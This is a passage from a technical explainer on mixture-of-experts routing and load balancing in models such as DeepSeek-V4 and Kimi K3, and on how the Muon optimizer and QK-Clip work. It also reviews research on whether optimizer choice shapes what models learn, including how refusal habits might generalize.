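DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on another method, which adds an adjustable bias $b_e$ to each expert's score when selecting the top 8. After each training step, it lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of every underloaded one. The weight $g_e$ still depends on the original score. Suppose two experts with scores of 0.60 and 0.55 are candidates for the last place. If their biases are −0.04 and +0.02, their adjusted scores are 0.56 and 0.57, so the second expert is selected, but its output is still weighted using 0.55.

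The bias adds no gradient, so training does not reward the model for even loads. It still affects specialization indirectly, because it changes which tokens each expert receives and learns from. DeepSeek also kept a small added loss, with a weight of 0.0001 in V4, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

Su's Quantile Balancing, which Moonshot adopted for K3, calculates the bias directly instead of adjusting it in small steps. For each token $t$, let $\tau_t$ be the score, bias included, of the best expert that just missed selection. Expert $e$ then needs a bias above $\tau_t - s_{t,e}$ to be among the top $K$. With $E$ experts, an even load means that each one handles a fraction $K/E$ of the tokens, so the method sets

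$$b_e = \operatorname{quantile}_{K/E}\{\tau_t - s_{t,e}\}$$

which is the value that a fraction $K/E$ of these differences fall below. For example, suppose a layer selects 2 of 8 experts, so each should handle a quarter of the tokens. With no bias, one expert wins four tokens out of eight, and its differences for those four are −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. A bias of −0.35 leaves it with only the first two. The biases of the other experts change at the same time and move the cutoffs, so the result is not exact, and the method recalculates the biases at every training step.

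Calculating the quantile exactly over millions of tokens on many machines would require a lot of communication. K3 therefore sorts the differences into 1,000 bins per expert and estimates the quantile from the counts, according to an outside summary of Kimi's report. SemiAnalysis notes that this method removes the rule-of-thumb updates that earlier designs needed.

Quantile Balancing, like DeepSeek's method, gives each expert one bias for the whole batch. This evens out the total load but lets a single document rely heavily on a few experts, so experts can specialize by subject more than they could under a loss applied to each document. To keep the chips equally busy anyway, K3's training system gives them spare slots for extra copies of experts.

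DeepSeek-V4's first three expert layers pick experts with a fixed formula based on the token's identity, instead of learned selection. The word "bank" therefore goes to the same six experts in an article about rivers as in one about money. In those layers, a word also goes to the same experts whether or not the request is harmful. The later layers choose experts by score, as usual.

### What controlled comparisons have measured

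While designing K2, Moonshot trained small models with different total numbers of experts, all using 8 routed experts and one shared expert per token. More experts consistently lowered the loss at the same computation per token. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much training computation as one with 384, and a model with 256, the number in DeepSeek-V3, needed 1.15 times as much. These runs compared loss, so they don't show whether the extra experts changed any disposition.

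The effect of load balancing is easier to isolate, because the architecture can stay the same. In *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Neitemeier, Li and colleagues at the German company Aleph Alpha trained six models on 100 billion tokens each, all with 7.5 billion weights and 6 of 256 experts selected. They compared their exact version of Quantile Balancing with one that averages estimates from separate machines. They also combined the exact version with the older added loss, and with a method of their own that puts each expert's excess load directly into the gradient of its score.

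The table gives four of the results. The load figures give the load on the busiest expert in the worst layer, as a multiple of its even share. The last column is the average bits per byte on six benchmarks, where lower is better.

| Method | Busiest expert, whole batch | Busiest expert, one machine's portion | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged Quantile Balancing | 1.92 | 6.96 | 0.678 |
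| Exact Quantile Balancing | 1.74 | 6.38 | 0.657 |
| Exact, with the older added loss | 1.71 | 5.71 | 0.685 |
| Exact, with load errors in the gradient | 1.60 | 4.49 | 0.676 |

Under exact Quantile Balancing, the busiest expert received less than twice an even share of the whole batch, but more than six times an even share of one machine's portion. This suggests that particular texts relied heavily on particular experts, which would be expected if the experts had specialized. The added loss reduced this unevenness somewhat, and the gradient method reduced it more.

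The balancing method also seemed to affect some skills more than others. Adding the older loss to exact Quantile Balancing hardly changed the result on HellaSwag (0.770 to 0.774), but on MBPP, a test of short programs, it raised the bits per byte from 0.578 to 0.663. Neitemeier and colleagues trained only one model per method, so they cannot tell how much of this difference is due to chance. In a longer comparison of 500 billion tokens, exact Quantile Balancing averaged 48.25 percent accuracy alone and 48.56 percent with a version of the gradient method. These results give some reason to think that balancing affects specialization. They provide no evidence either way about disposition, because the experiment measured load and benchmark performance, and its models had no post-training to teach them to refuse.

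### Where a model computes a behavior

A dense feed-forward layer can itself be written as a mixture. Its output is a sum of contributions from thousands of simple units, called neurons:

$$F(x) = \sum_n v_n\, \phi(u_n \cdot x)$$

Each neuron compares the token with its input weights $u_n$, applies the nonlinear function $\phi$, and adds a multiple of its output weights $v_n$ to the layer's output. If we divide a layer of 16,384 neurons into eight blocks of 2,048, call each block an expert, and keep all eight active at a weight of 1, the layer's output stays the same. An MoE layer differs only in that it skips most blocks for each token and adjusts the weights of the rest. If the skipped blocks would have contributed almost nothing, the two layers produce nearly the same output.

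The same reasoning applies to any finding that refusal depends on a few experts. Such a finding would show where that model computes refusal and how easily damage to those experts could disrupt it, but not that the model refuses more often, or in different cases, than a dense model trained on the same data. A dense model might depend just as heavily on a small group of neurons, which would be harder to notice because the architecture doesn't separate them from the rest. Bosco and Srinivasan's work on refusal also supports this reasoning, since very different architectures in their study shared much of their internal signal for harmful requests.

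Load balancing also makes an expert that handles only refusals unlikely, at least while it is in force. Suppose refusals make up 0.1 percent of training tokens. Under even balancing, each of V3's routed experts processes 3.1 percent of all tokens. Even if one expert processed every refusal token, those would be only about 3 percent of the tokens it handled, so removing it would probably damage more than refusal.

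Finer experts could still produce different dispositions, even though the router is trained to reduce the training loss. In a dense model, every refusal example in post-training adjusts the same feed-forward weights that later process all other requests. In a mixture, each token of the example adjusts only the shared experts and the few routed experts it passes through. A later request in an unusual format or a rare language may go through routed experts that learned little from those examples. The mixture might then refuse familiar kinds of request as reliably as the dense model does, but unfamiliar ones less reliably.

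Even in a model with many small experts, attention, the shared experts and the router handle every token, so a habit stored there would carry over to unfamiliar requests. The router also sees a state that earlier layers have already processed. If that state marks a request as harmful regardless of its language, the router may send it to similar experts. Habits therefore seem most likely to fail to carry over when post-training teaches them with a few very similar examples, and less likely when the model picks them up from the whole of its training text.

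A controlled comparison of a dense model and a mixture could test this by measuring refusals on familiar and unfamiliar requests separately. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open family of models that might allow a rougher comparison. The family includes a dense model with 32 billion weights and a mixture with 36 billion, of which 4 billion are active, along with smaller dense models and a larger mixture. Comparing these models would be informative only to the extent that they share data and post-training.

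Even with identical data, matching the training would be difficult. DeepSeek linked extreme values in V4's expert layers to sudden jumps in its training loss, and routing seemed to make those values worse, so a mixture may need stabilizing measures that a dense model does not. Routing can also make the same model's answers vary. When two experts have almost equal scores for the last slot, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and rounding can depend on which other requests the software processes at the same time. DeepSeek wrote software for V4 whose results do not depend on the other requests in the batch. Without such software, a tester should repeat each prompt, because a model that is close to refusing might refuse on one run and comply on another because of rounding, not its dispositions.

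## How the Muon optimizer works and who trains with it

The optimizer runs only during training, unlike attention layers and experts, which also run when the finished model processes tokens. The choice of optimizer affects the finished model only through the values of its weights. Two models with the same architecture, running on the same software, can therefore differ because one was trained with AdamW and the other with Muon.

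### AdamW

AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight $w$. If $g_t$ is the weight's gradient at step $t$, then:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda w_{t-1}\right)$$

The average $m$ smooths the gradient over recent steps, and $v$ smooths its square. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay.

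Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ removes the gradient's scale, so a weight whose gradient is always 0.001 moves as far per step as one whose gradient is always 10. A weight moves less when its gradient keeps changing sign. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 and $\beta_1$ is 0.9, the size of $m$ settles at about 0.05, and the weight moves about 5 percent of a full step.

AdamW's predecessor, Adam, had no separate term for weight decay. Developers added the decay to the gradient, so Adam's division made the decay stronger for some weights than for others. AdamW instead shrinks every weight by the same proportion. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), AdamW was the unchallenged default for nearly a decade.

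### Muon

AdamW updates each weight separately, while Muon works on the whole matrix, which a layer uses to turn one list of numbers into another. Muon relies on the fact that any matrix $M$ is a sum of simple parts:

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part of a matrix's singular value decomposition takes the input's component along a direction $v_i$, multiplies it by a number $\sigma_i$ called a singular value, and outputs the result along a direction $u_i$. Muon keeps the directions and replaces every singular value with 1. For a square matrix, this gives the nearest orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect its input but not stretch it.

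In the form that Moonshot used for Kimi K2, with $G_t$ as the gradient of an $n \times m$ matrix $W$, the update is:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad O_t = 0.2\sqrt{\max(n,m)}\;\mathrm{NS}(M_t), \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,(O_t + \lambda W_{t-1})$$

The momentum $M_t$ accumulates recent gradients, and $\mu$ sets how quickly older ones fade. NS stands for Newton-Schulz, the procedure that replaces the singular values.

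The factor in front of NS corrects for the size of the matrix. After orthogonalization, the squares of all entries add up to the smaller of $n$ and $m$, so a typical entry has size $1/\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$. For one of K2's expert matrices, with 7,168 by 2,048 weights, that is about 0.012. The factor raises the typical size to 0.2 for matrices of every shape, which matches the usual size of an AdamW update. PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, now includes Muon and offers this scaling as an option. According to its documentation, developers can then reuse the step size and weight decay they tuned for AdamW.

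### A worked example

Suppose the gradient of a small matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $G$ by the vector (1, 1) gives (19, 19), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the singular values of $G$ are 19 and 1. The table shows how far three optimizers would move the weights in these two directions, not counting the step size.

| Optimizer | Update matrix | Movement along (1, 1) | Movement along (1, −1) |
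|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | [[10, 9], [9, 10]] | 19 | 1 |
| Adam, first step | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | 2 | 0 |
| Muon, first step | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 | 1 |

Gradient descent moves 19 times further in one direction than in the other. On Adam's first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\hat v$ equals its square, so each weight's update depends only on the sign of its gradient. All four signs are positive, so Adam ignores the difference between 9 and 10 and doesn't move in the second direction at all. In later steps the averages combine different gradients, so Adam usually makes some progress in weak directions too.

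Adam's step depends on how the gradient's singular directions line up with the rows and columns of the matrix. The gradient [[19, 0], [0, 1]] has the same singular values as $G$, but Adam's first step on it would be [[1, 0], [0, 1]], the same as Muon's. Muon treats the singular values the same way whatever their directions.

The blog post *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* describes Muon's update as steepest descent under the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. If we scale all three updates to a largest singular value of 1, a small step lowers the loss at a rate of 19 for Adam, 19.05 for gradient descent and 20 for Muon. Muon's rate is the sum of the gradient's singular values, so its advantage can be larger in a matrix with thousands of weak directions. But a weak direction may contain a rare, useful pattern or only noise from the current batch,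 and Muon strengthens both.

### The Newton-Schulz iterations

Calculating the singular values exactly at every step would be slow. Newton-Schulz uses only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do quickly. It divides the momentum matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats:

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^{\top})X + c\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

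This leaves the directions unchanged and turns each singular value $\sigma$ into $a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5$. The usual coefficients, $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$, quickly enlarge small values, while larger ones move back and forth around 1.

In the example, the singular values start at 0.999 and 0.053. Over five iterations, the smaller one moves to 0.18, 0.59, 1.20, 0.92 and finally 0.79, while the one that started larger ends at 0.70. The larger value was about 19 times the smaller at the start, and the two end nearly equal, though neither is exactly 1. *AdamW or Muon?*, a small comparison of the two optimizers by lucaslingle, gives about 0.7 to 1.3 as the general range for the singular values of Muon's updates.

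Very weak directions need more iterations. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, point out that Newton-Schulz fails to bring the smallest singular values up to 1. Each iteration multiplies a tiny value by at most 3.4445, so one that starts at 0.0001 reaches only about 0.05 after five. DeepSeek uses ten iterations for V4. The first eight use the coefficients above, and the last two use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which settle the values at 1. These ten iterations would bring a value of 0.0001 to about 1.

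### Weights that stay on AdamW

Laboratories that use Muon still train some weights with AdamW. Keller Jordan, who proposed Muon with six colleagues in 2024, intended it only for the matrices inside a network. *Muon optimizer* recommends AdamW for the embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers), the output layer and any parameters that are single numbers or lists. A list has just one singular value, so orthogonalizing it would only set its length to a fixed value. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the same division, with AdamW also training the normalization weights and a few small parameters of the residual connections.

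Laboratories disagree about whether to use Muon for the router in a mixture of experts. Alibaba's report on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next suggests that the rows of the router's matrix, one for each expert, are largely independent, which would leave Muon no shared structure to use. Alibaba also found that Muon made the router unstable early in training and brought no significant gain, so it kept the router on AdamW. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, tested this choice with three seeds per setting, but found that when Muon trained the rest of the network, moving the router to AdamW made the experts' loads shift more during the first part of training and slightly raised the loss. Those models had only 55 and 108 million active weights, so the result may not hold for a model the size of Qwen's.

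### How much training Muon saves

Muon stores one extra number per weight, compared with AdamW's two, but it requires more computation. Jordan estimates the added time at less than 3 percent. It can be higher in very large models, because Newton-Schulz needs the whole matrix, which may be spread over many machines. *Dion* (2025) estimates that running Newton-Schulz on the feed-forward matrices of a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B would take around 24 seconds per step. In theory, the overhead at that scale is 0.5 percent if no machine repeats another's work, but the software of the time could not avoid such repetition.

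Muon is worthwhile only if it saves more computation than it adds, and estimates of the saving vary widely. *Muon* (2025), which combines the optimizer with latent attention and experts, reports that it reached the same loss as AdamW with 48 to 52 percent of the computation. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), the American company Essential AI found a much smaller advantage, with Muon needing 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens. In lucaslingle's comparison, with 1.2 billion weights and about 26 billion tokens, the best losses were 2.514 for Muon and 2.516 for AdamW. The post calls this margin nontrivial, but a different seed might well reverse it.

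Batch size may explain some of the disagreement. Essential AI found that Muon's advantage stayed the same or grew as batch size increased. lucaslingle used about 262,000 tokens per step, a size tuned for AdamW, whereas Llama 3 405B was trained with 16 million. Large laboratories may therefore gain more from Muon than small experiments suggest.

Even the modest estimate of Muon's savings matters at the scale of Kimi K2, which Moonshot trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. To reach the same loss, AdamW would have needed 17 to 18 trillion tokens if Muon saved 10 to 15 percent, and 31 trillion if it saved half.

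### Attention scores that grow without bound

Moonshot took Muon from small experiments to large language models. In early 2025 it trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, using Muon with weight decay and the scaling described above. *Kimi K2* reports that Muon substantially outperformed AdamW at equal model size and with equal data.

In larger models trained with Muon, some attention scores kept growing, which was a new problem. In a trial model with 53 billion weights, the highest scores soon passed 1,000. *QK-Clip*, by Moonshot's Jianlin Su, describes the same problem in attempts to train models with more than 100 billion weights. Moonshot saw it less often with AdamW.

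Scores this large make training unstable. In the softmax, a token that scores 20 points higher than another gets about 500 million times its share of attention. The head then attends to a single token, and the gradient has almost no effect on which one. Rounding errors also matter more, because an error of 0.1 percent in a score of 1,000 is a whole point, which can change a token's share by a factor of 2.7. These problems may cause a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss, from which the model sometimes never recovers.

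Moonshot considered two existing remedies. One caps the scores just before the softmax, but the products of queries and keys can still grow before the cap is applied. The other normalizes every query and key to a fixed length. This doesn't suit multi-head latent attention, which K2 uses, because the software never builds the full keys.

Moonshot's own remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each training step, it looks up the highest score $S_h$ that head $h$ produced in the batch. If $S_h$ is above a threshold $\tau$, it rescales that head's two matrices:

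$$\gamma_h = \frac{\tau}{S_h}, \qquad W_q^h \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\;W_q^h, \qquad W_k^h \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\;W_k^h$$

K2's threshold was 100. If a head's highest score were 400, $\gamma_h$ would be 0.25 and QK-Clip would halve both matrices. Because each score is a product of the two, all of the head's scores would fall to a quarter of their value, bringing the highest down to 100. The head's attention would also become more even. A lead of 8 points over another token, or odds of about 3,000 to 1, would shrink to 2 points, or about 7 to 1. In practice each correction is probably small, because QK-Clip checks the scores after every step. A highest score of 102 would shrink each matrix by only 1 percent.

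In latent attention, the heads share a positional key, so rescaling it for one head would affect the others. QK-Clip leaves that key unchanged and instead multiplies the matching part of the head's query by the full $\gamma_h$.

Moonshot calls the combination of Muon and QK-Clip MuonClip. K2's highest scores rose quickly to 100, stayed there, and fell to a normal range after about 30 percent of training. An appendix to *Kimi K2* reports that QK-Clip acted at least once on 12.7 percent of the heads during the first 70,000 steps and on none after that. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Nobody trained a second K2 without clipping, so it's unclear whether the full run would have failed, but the trial model gave good reason to expect trouble.

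### Adoption after Kimi K2

DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 but did not need QK-Clip. V4's compressed entries serve directly as keys, so DeepSeek can normalize them along with the queries. The dot product of two normalized lists of 512 numbers is at most 512, so after the usual division by $\sqrt{512}$, no attention score can exceed about 23 unless the learned scaling factors raise it.

Moonshot changed the optimizer again for Kimi K3, to Per-Head Muon, which rescales each attention head's part of a matrix separately. Suppose two heads need to respond more to the same input direction, but the gradient is 10 for one and 1 for the other. Ordinary Muon treats them as one matrix with the column (10, 1) and rescales it to (0.995, 0.0995), so the second head's update is still a tenth of the first's. Per-Head Muon gives both heads an update of 1. Kimi's K3 announcement gives the purpose as "more adaptive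 learning at scale".

Most leading open mixture-of-experts models now use Muon, according to Hernanz, who compared their published recipes. Several reports do not state which optimizer trains the router, so the table marks a router as "Muon (inferred)" where the recipe does not exclude it from Muon.

| Model | Developer | Optimizer for most matrices | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Muon | Muon (inferred) |
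| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek, China | Muon | Muon (inferred) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | Muon, per head in attention | Muon (inferred) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba, China | Muon | AdamW |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Xiaomi, China | AdamW, then a variant of Muon | AdamW |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, United States | Muon | Not given |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA, United States | AdamW | Not given |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI, United States | AdamW | Not given |

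The evidence that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with Muon is indirect. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the inference assumes that Z.ai kept the settings of GLM-4.5, which it trained with Muon, using AdamW only for embeddings, biases and normalization weights. Xiaomi switched to its own variant of Muon partway through training.

Developers outside China have also used Muon. Besides Arcee AI, the Western developer Poolside tried it in preliminary runs for its Laguna M.1 model, and the South Korean model Motif 3 was trained with it. The comparison covers only models with published recipes, so it leaves out the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If a Chinese model behaves differently from one of those, the difference can't simply be attributed to Muon, because those three companies may use it too.

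### Why laboratories chose it

Moonshot uses Muon mainly for its token efficiency. *Kimi K2* argues that high-quality text is becoming scarce, so labs need to get more out of each token. DeepSeek cites faster convergence and better stability.

DeepSeek's claim of stability needs some qualification. Moonshot had to invent QK-Clip because Muon made attention less stable, and DeepSeek itself still had loss spikes in V4. Hernanz describes worse problems in other models. In Poolside's preliminary runs, using Muon without Moonshot's scaling caused the experts to start collapsing at about 450 billion tokens, and training eventually failed. Experts also collapsed in early runs of Trinity Large, and its developers made six changes at once to fix this, so it isn't clear which one worked. Muon seems to be stable once a laboratory has found the right settings and safeguards.

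Moonshot and DeepSeek justify their choice of Muon by training loss, attention scores and how smoothly training ran. Neither gives a behavioral reason or reports testing whether the optimizer changes how often a model refuses requests or flatters users. Moonshot's comparison of AdamW and Muon at equal size and with equal data would have been a good opportunity for such a test, but *Kimi K2* cites it only as evidence of efficiency.

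## What a change of optimizer changes in the trained model

A neural network's loss has many minima, and Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimizer helps determine which one training reaches. AdamW and Muon update the weights differently, so they may lead to different minima, and the resulting models may behave differently. If the loss had only one minimum, every optimizer that works would reach it, and the choice would affect only the speed of training.

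For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts $w_1 a + w_2 b$, and its only training example has $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and a target of 10. Any weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 10$ fit this example perfectly. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent moves the first weight twice as far as the second, because its gradient is twice as large, and ends at (4, 2). An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient, as Adam does on its first step, moves both weights equally and ends at (3.33, 3.33). Both models predict 10 for the training example, so they have the same loss, but for a new input with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the gradient descent model predicts 2 and the sign-based one predicts 3.33.

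Most experiments that compare optimizers measure either a model's capability or its features, which are the patterns in the input that the network's internal numbers represent. These experiments don't measure refusal or honesty directly, so any conclusion about either has to be inferred.

### Forgetting and sparsity in small networks

Pascanu and colleagues take their examples of forgetting from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different scrambled order. They compared AdamW, SGD (stochastic gradient descent, which follows the plain gradient of small batches) and Shampoo, an older relative of Muon. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. If it used only the current gradient $G = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, its update would be

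$$(GG^{\top})^{-1/4}\,G\,(G^{\top}G)^{-1/4} = UV^{\top}$$

which is Muon's update without momentum. Over 10 seeds, with the same starting weights for all three optimizers, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy at the end, because they forgot less of the earlier versions. In another test, a network trained on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Reducing Adam's step size did not help.

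Pascanu and colleagues' other example is an optimizer that multiplies each weight's step by a power of the weight's own size. Weights near zero then hardly move, so training relies on a few large weights, and a developer can delete most of the rest. An earlier method achieved the same effect by changing how the weights enter the network's formula. The researchers accept that a redesigned network can often do what a redesigned optimizer does, but note that someone who fine-tunes a released model can change only the optimizer.

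The forgetting tests measure capability, and the weight-deletion example concerns how the network stores what it has learned. Pascanu and colleagues compare these examples to thought experiments, and the examples don't carry over directly to language models. Pretraining usually mixes subjects instead of teaching them one after another, but post-training happens in successive stages, so an optimizer that reduces forgetting might help a refusal habit from one stage survive the next.

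### Adam and gradient descent

Researchers questioned how Adam affects the learned solution before they asked the same about Muon. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with gradient descent on classifying points in a plane. One class formed a cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. Horizontal position alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster.

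A network with 100 hidden units, trained to classify points in a plane, learned a straight vertical boundary under gradient descent, so its predictions did not depend on the points' height. Under Adam, it learned a bent boundary close to the best one. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that this difference arises for a simplified loss and a version of Adam that uses only the signs of the gradient. Gradient descent gradually turns every hidden unit toward the horizontal direction. Sign-based steps are equally large in both directions, so some units also learn to respond to height.

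They also tested six datasets with spurious features, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a network that learns to recognize water birds may rely on the water in the background. Networks trained with Adam generalized better than those trained with SGD on all six datasets. For four of them, including two text datasets, they measured accuracy in the worst-scoring subgroup. One of the text datasets, CivilComments, is used to train classifiers to detect toxic online comments. A classifier that flags harmless comments because they mention a particular group has something close to a disposition.

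The comparison shows that an optimizer can affect which cues a network uses. The models compared classify text rather than write it, so a chatbot's answers might not differ in the same way. Large laboratories also don't choose between Adam and SGD, since SGD trains language models poorly.

### Rare facts

Muon's change to AdamW's update should help a model learn things that are rare in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a model with 160 million weights to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. A few of these people appeared very often in the training data, and most appeared rarely. The model learned the frequent people almost perfectly with Muon, Adam or SGD. It learned the rare people substantially better with Muon than with Adam, and better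 with Adam than with SGD.

A weight matrix can store a fact, such as a person's birthday, much as linear attention does, as the product of a key (the person's name) and a value (the birthday). Suppose a matrix has to learn two facts with unrelated keys and values, and one appears nine times as often as the other. Each fact then has its own direction in the gradient, and at the start the frequent one is about nine times as strong. Gradient descent moves nine times as far toward the frequent fact, while Muon moves equally toward both. Adam also treats the facts equally if each has its own weights, but if they share weights, it can make little progress on the rare one.

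Wang and colleagues studied a model with a single matrix. They proved that once Muon has trained the model to be nearly certain of its best-learned fact, the model is nearly as certain of its worst-learned one. With gradient descent, the probability of the worst-learned fact instead approaches zero as the number of facts grows.

A 160-million-weight model trained on web text had a loss after 10,000 steps of 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Using Muon only for the queries and keys gave 3.89. Using it only for the other attention and feed-forward matrices gave 3.59, or 94 percent of the full improvement. Other research suggests that a transformer stores facts mainly in these matrices.

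This is evidence about capability, and it may partly reflect how quickly the models learned. They were trained for the same number of steps rather than to the same loss, and models learn rare facts last, so a model trained with Adam might catch up with more training.

Applying the result to honesty or refusal assumes that models learn rare conduct the same way they learn rare facts. Frank admissions of mistakes may be rare in web text, but so are detailed threats. Under that assumption, Muon should help a model learn both, and post-training would still strongly influence which it produces. The result therefore doesn't predict whether a model trained with Muon would be more or less honest.

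### Strong and weak features

Equal attention to every direction can also do harm. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, start from a network with two layers and no nonlinear functions, in which theory can follow each feature separately. Every feature has a target strength $\lambda$, and its learned strength $\theta$ starts near zero. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give its rate of growth for suitably standardized data:

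$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta\,(\lambda - \theta) \;\;\text{(gradient descent)}, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sqrt{\theta}\;\mathrm{sign}(\lambda - \theta) \;\;\text{(Muon)}$$

Suppose two features have targets of 4 and 1, and both start at 0.001. Under gradient descent, when the stronger feature is half learned, the weaker one has reached less than 1 percent of its target. Gradient descent therefore passes through simple solutions on the way to complex ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Muon does not show this bias in this idealized setting, because both features grow at the same rate and the weaker one is fully learned before the stronger one is half learned.

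To see whether it matters in a nonlinear network, Dragutinović and colleagues added a spurious feature to the MNIST training images, a bright pixel in a position unique to each digit. The network could identify a 3 from its shape or from the position of the pixel. They then tested the network on images with no added pixel and on images with the pixel for a different digit.

The network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for much longer than the one trained with Muon, which began to use the pixel earlier. By the end, the Muon network followed the pixel more often than the shape when the two disagreed. SGD also reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. The result reversed when Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter. This made the pixel the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first, while Muon learned the shape alongside it. Neither optimizer is generally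 better at ignoring spurious features, which qualifies the advantage Vasudeva and colleagues found for Adam over SGD.

This experiment uses a network's choices between conflicting cues to identify which features it relies on. Refusal training could involve a similar conflict. Suppose most of the harmful requests in the training examples contain words such as "kill" or "weapon". A model can fit these examples by learning to refuse because of the harm or because of the words. If it relies on the words, it may refuse to explain how to kill weeds but answer a dangerous request that is blandly worded. The optimizer could affect which rule the model relies on, but the direction of the effect would depend on how strong each cue is in the data, which is harder to measure than a pixel's brightness.

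Dragutinović and colleagues also studied tasks in which several parts share a simple rule. In one, a network had to map four numbers to four outputs. There were seven encodings for the numbers and seven output channels, but training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of encoding and channel. The network learned the shared rule when trained with SGD and answered correctly on all 49. When trained with a simplified Muon that computes the singular values exactly and has no momentum, it fitted the 14 combinations perfectly but did poorly on the rest.

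A two-layer transformer trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3 produced a similar result. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, almost as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon it could not. These are failures of capability, but a habit such as admitting uncertainty also has to carry over from the subjects in the training examples to others. A model that learned the habit separately for medicine and for law might not apply it to engineering.

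Most of these results compare Muon with SGD, which laboratories don't use to train large models, although in the pixel test SGD could also beat Adam. The drawbacks of switching from AdamW to Muon may therefore be smaller than these experiments suggest.

### What noisy batches restore

The idealized Muon calculates its gradient from all the training data, but real training uses a small batch at each step, which makes the gradient noisy. Jacobs and Burkholz found that this noise can restore the order of learning. Muon normally takes equal steps for strong and weak gradients. Suppose the true gradients in two directions are 2 and 1, and each batch adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The noise often reverses the sign of a step, but less often for the stronger gradient. Averaged over many batches, the steps are about 0.16 and 0.08, again proportional to the gradients.

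With strong noise, the average growth rate becomes

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sqrt{\theta}\,(\lambda - \theta)$$

apart from a change in the time scale. For the same two features, the weaker one has then reached about 19 percent of its target when the stronger one is half learned. That is between the 1 percent of gradient descent and the full 100 percent of Muon without noise. In networks with more layers, the features separate more clearly.

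Jacobs and Burkholz looked for the same effect in larger networks by measuring effective rank, which estimates how many directions a matrix uses:

$$\mathrm{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

A matrix with ten equal singular values has an effective rank of 10, and one with a single dominant value has an effective rank close to 1. If noise in training leads to simpler solutions, smaller batches should lower the effective rank because their gradients are noisier. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, the effective rank of the product of query and key matrices rose by about 42 percent from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million weights, trained on 3.2 billion tokens, the total effective rank rose by only 0.6 percent with a batch four times as large. That rise was well above the reported variation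 between runs but too small to suggest an important change in the model.

In practice, both optimizers use noisy gradients computed from batches, so the results for idealized Muon probably overstate the difference. Noise doesn't always remove the difference, since it also appeared in Dragutinović and colleagues' pixel and encoding experiments, which used batches. Frontier laboratories use very large batches, which reduce noise, but the effect depends on the size of the noise relative to the gradient, and the gradient may also be small for much of training. We can't determine from the theory alone how closely Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4 followed either pattern.

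### Robust and transferable features

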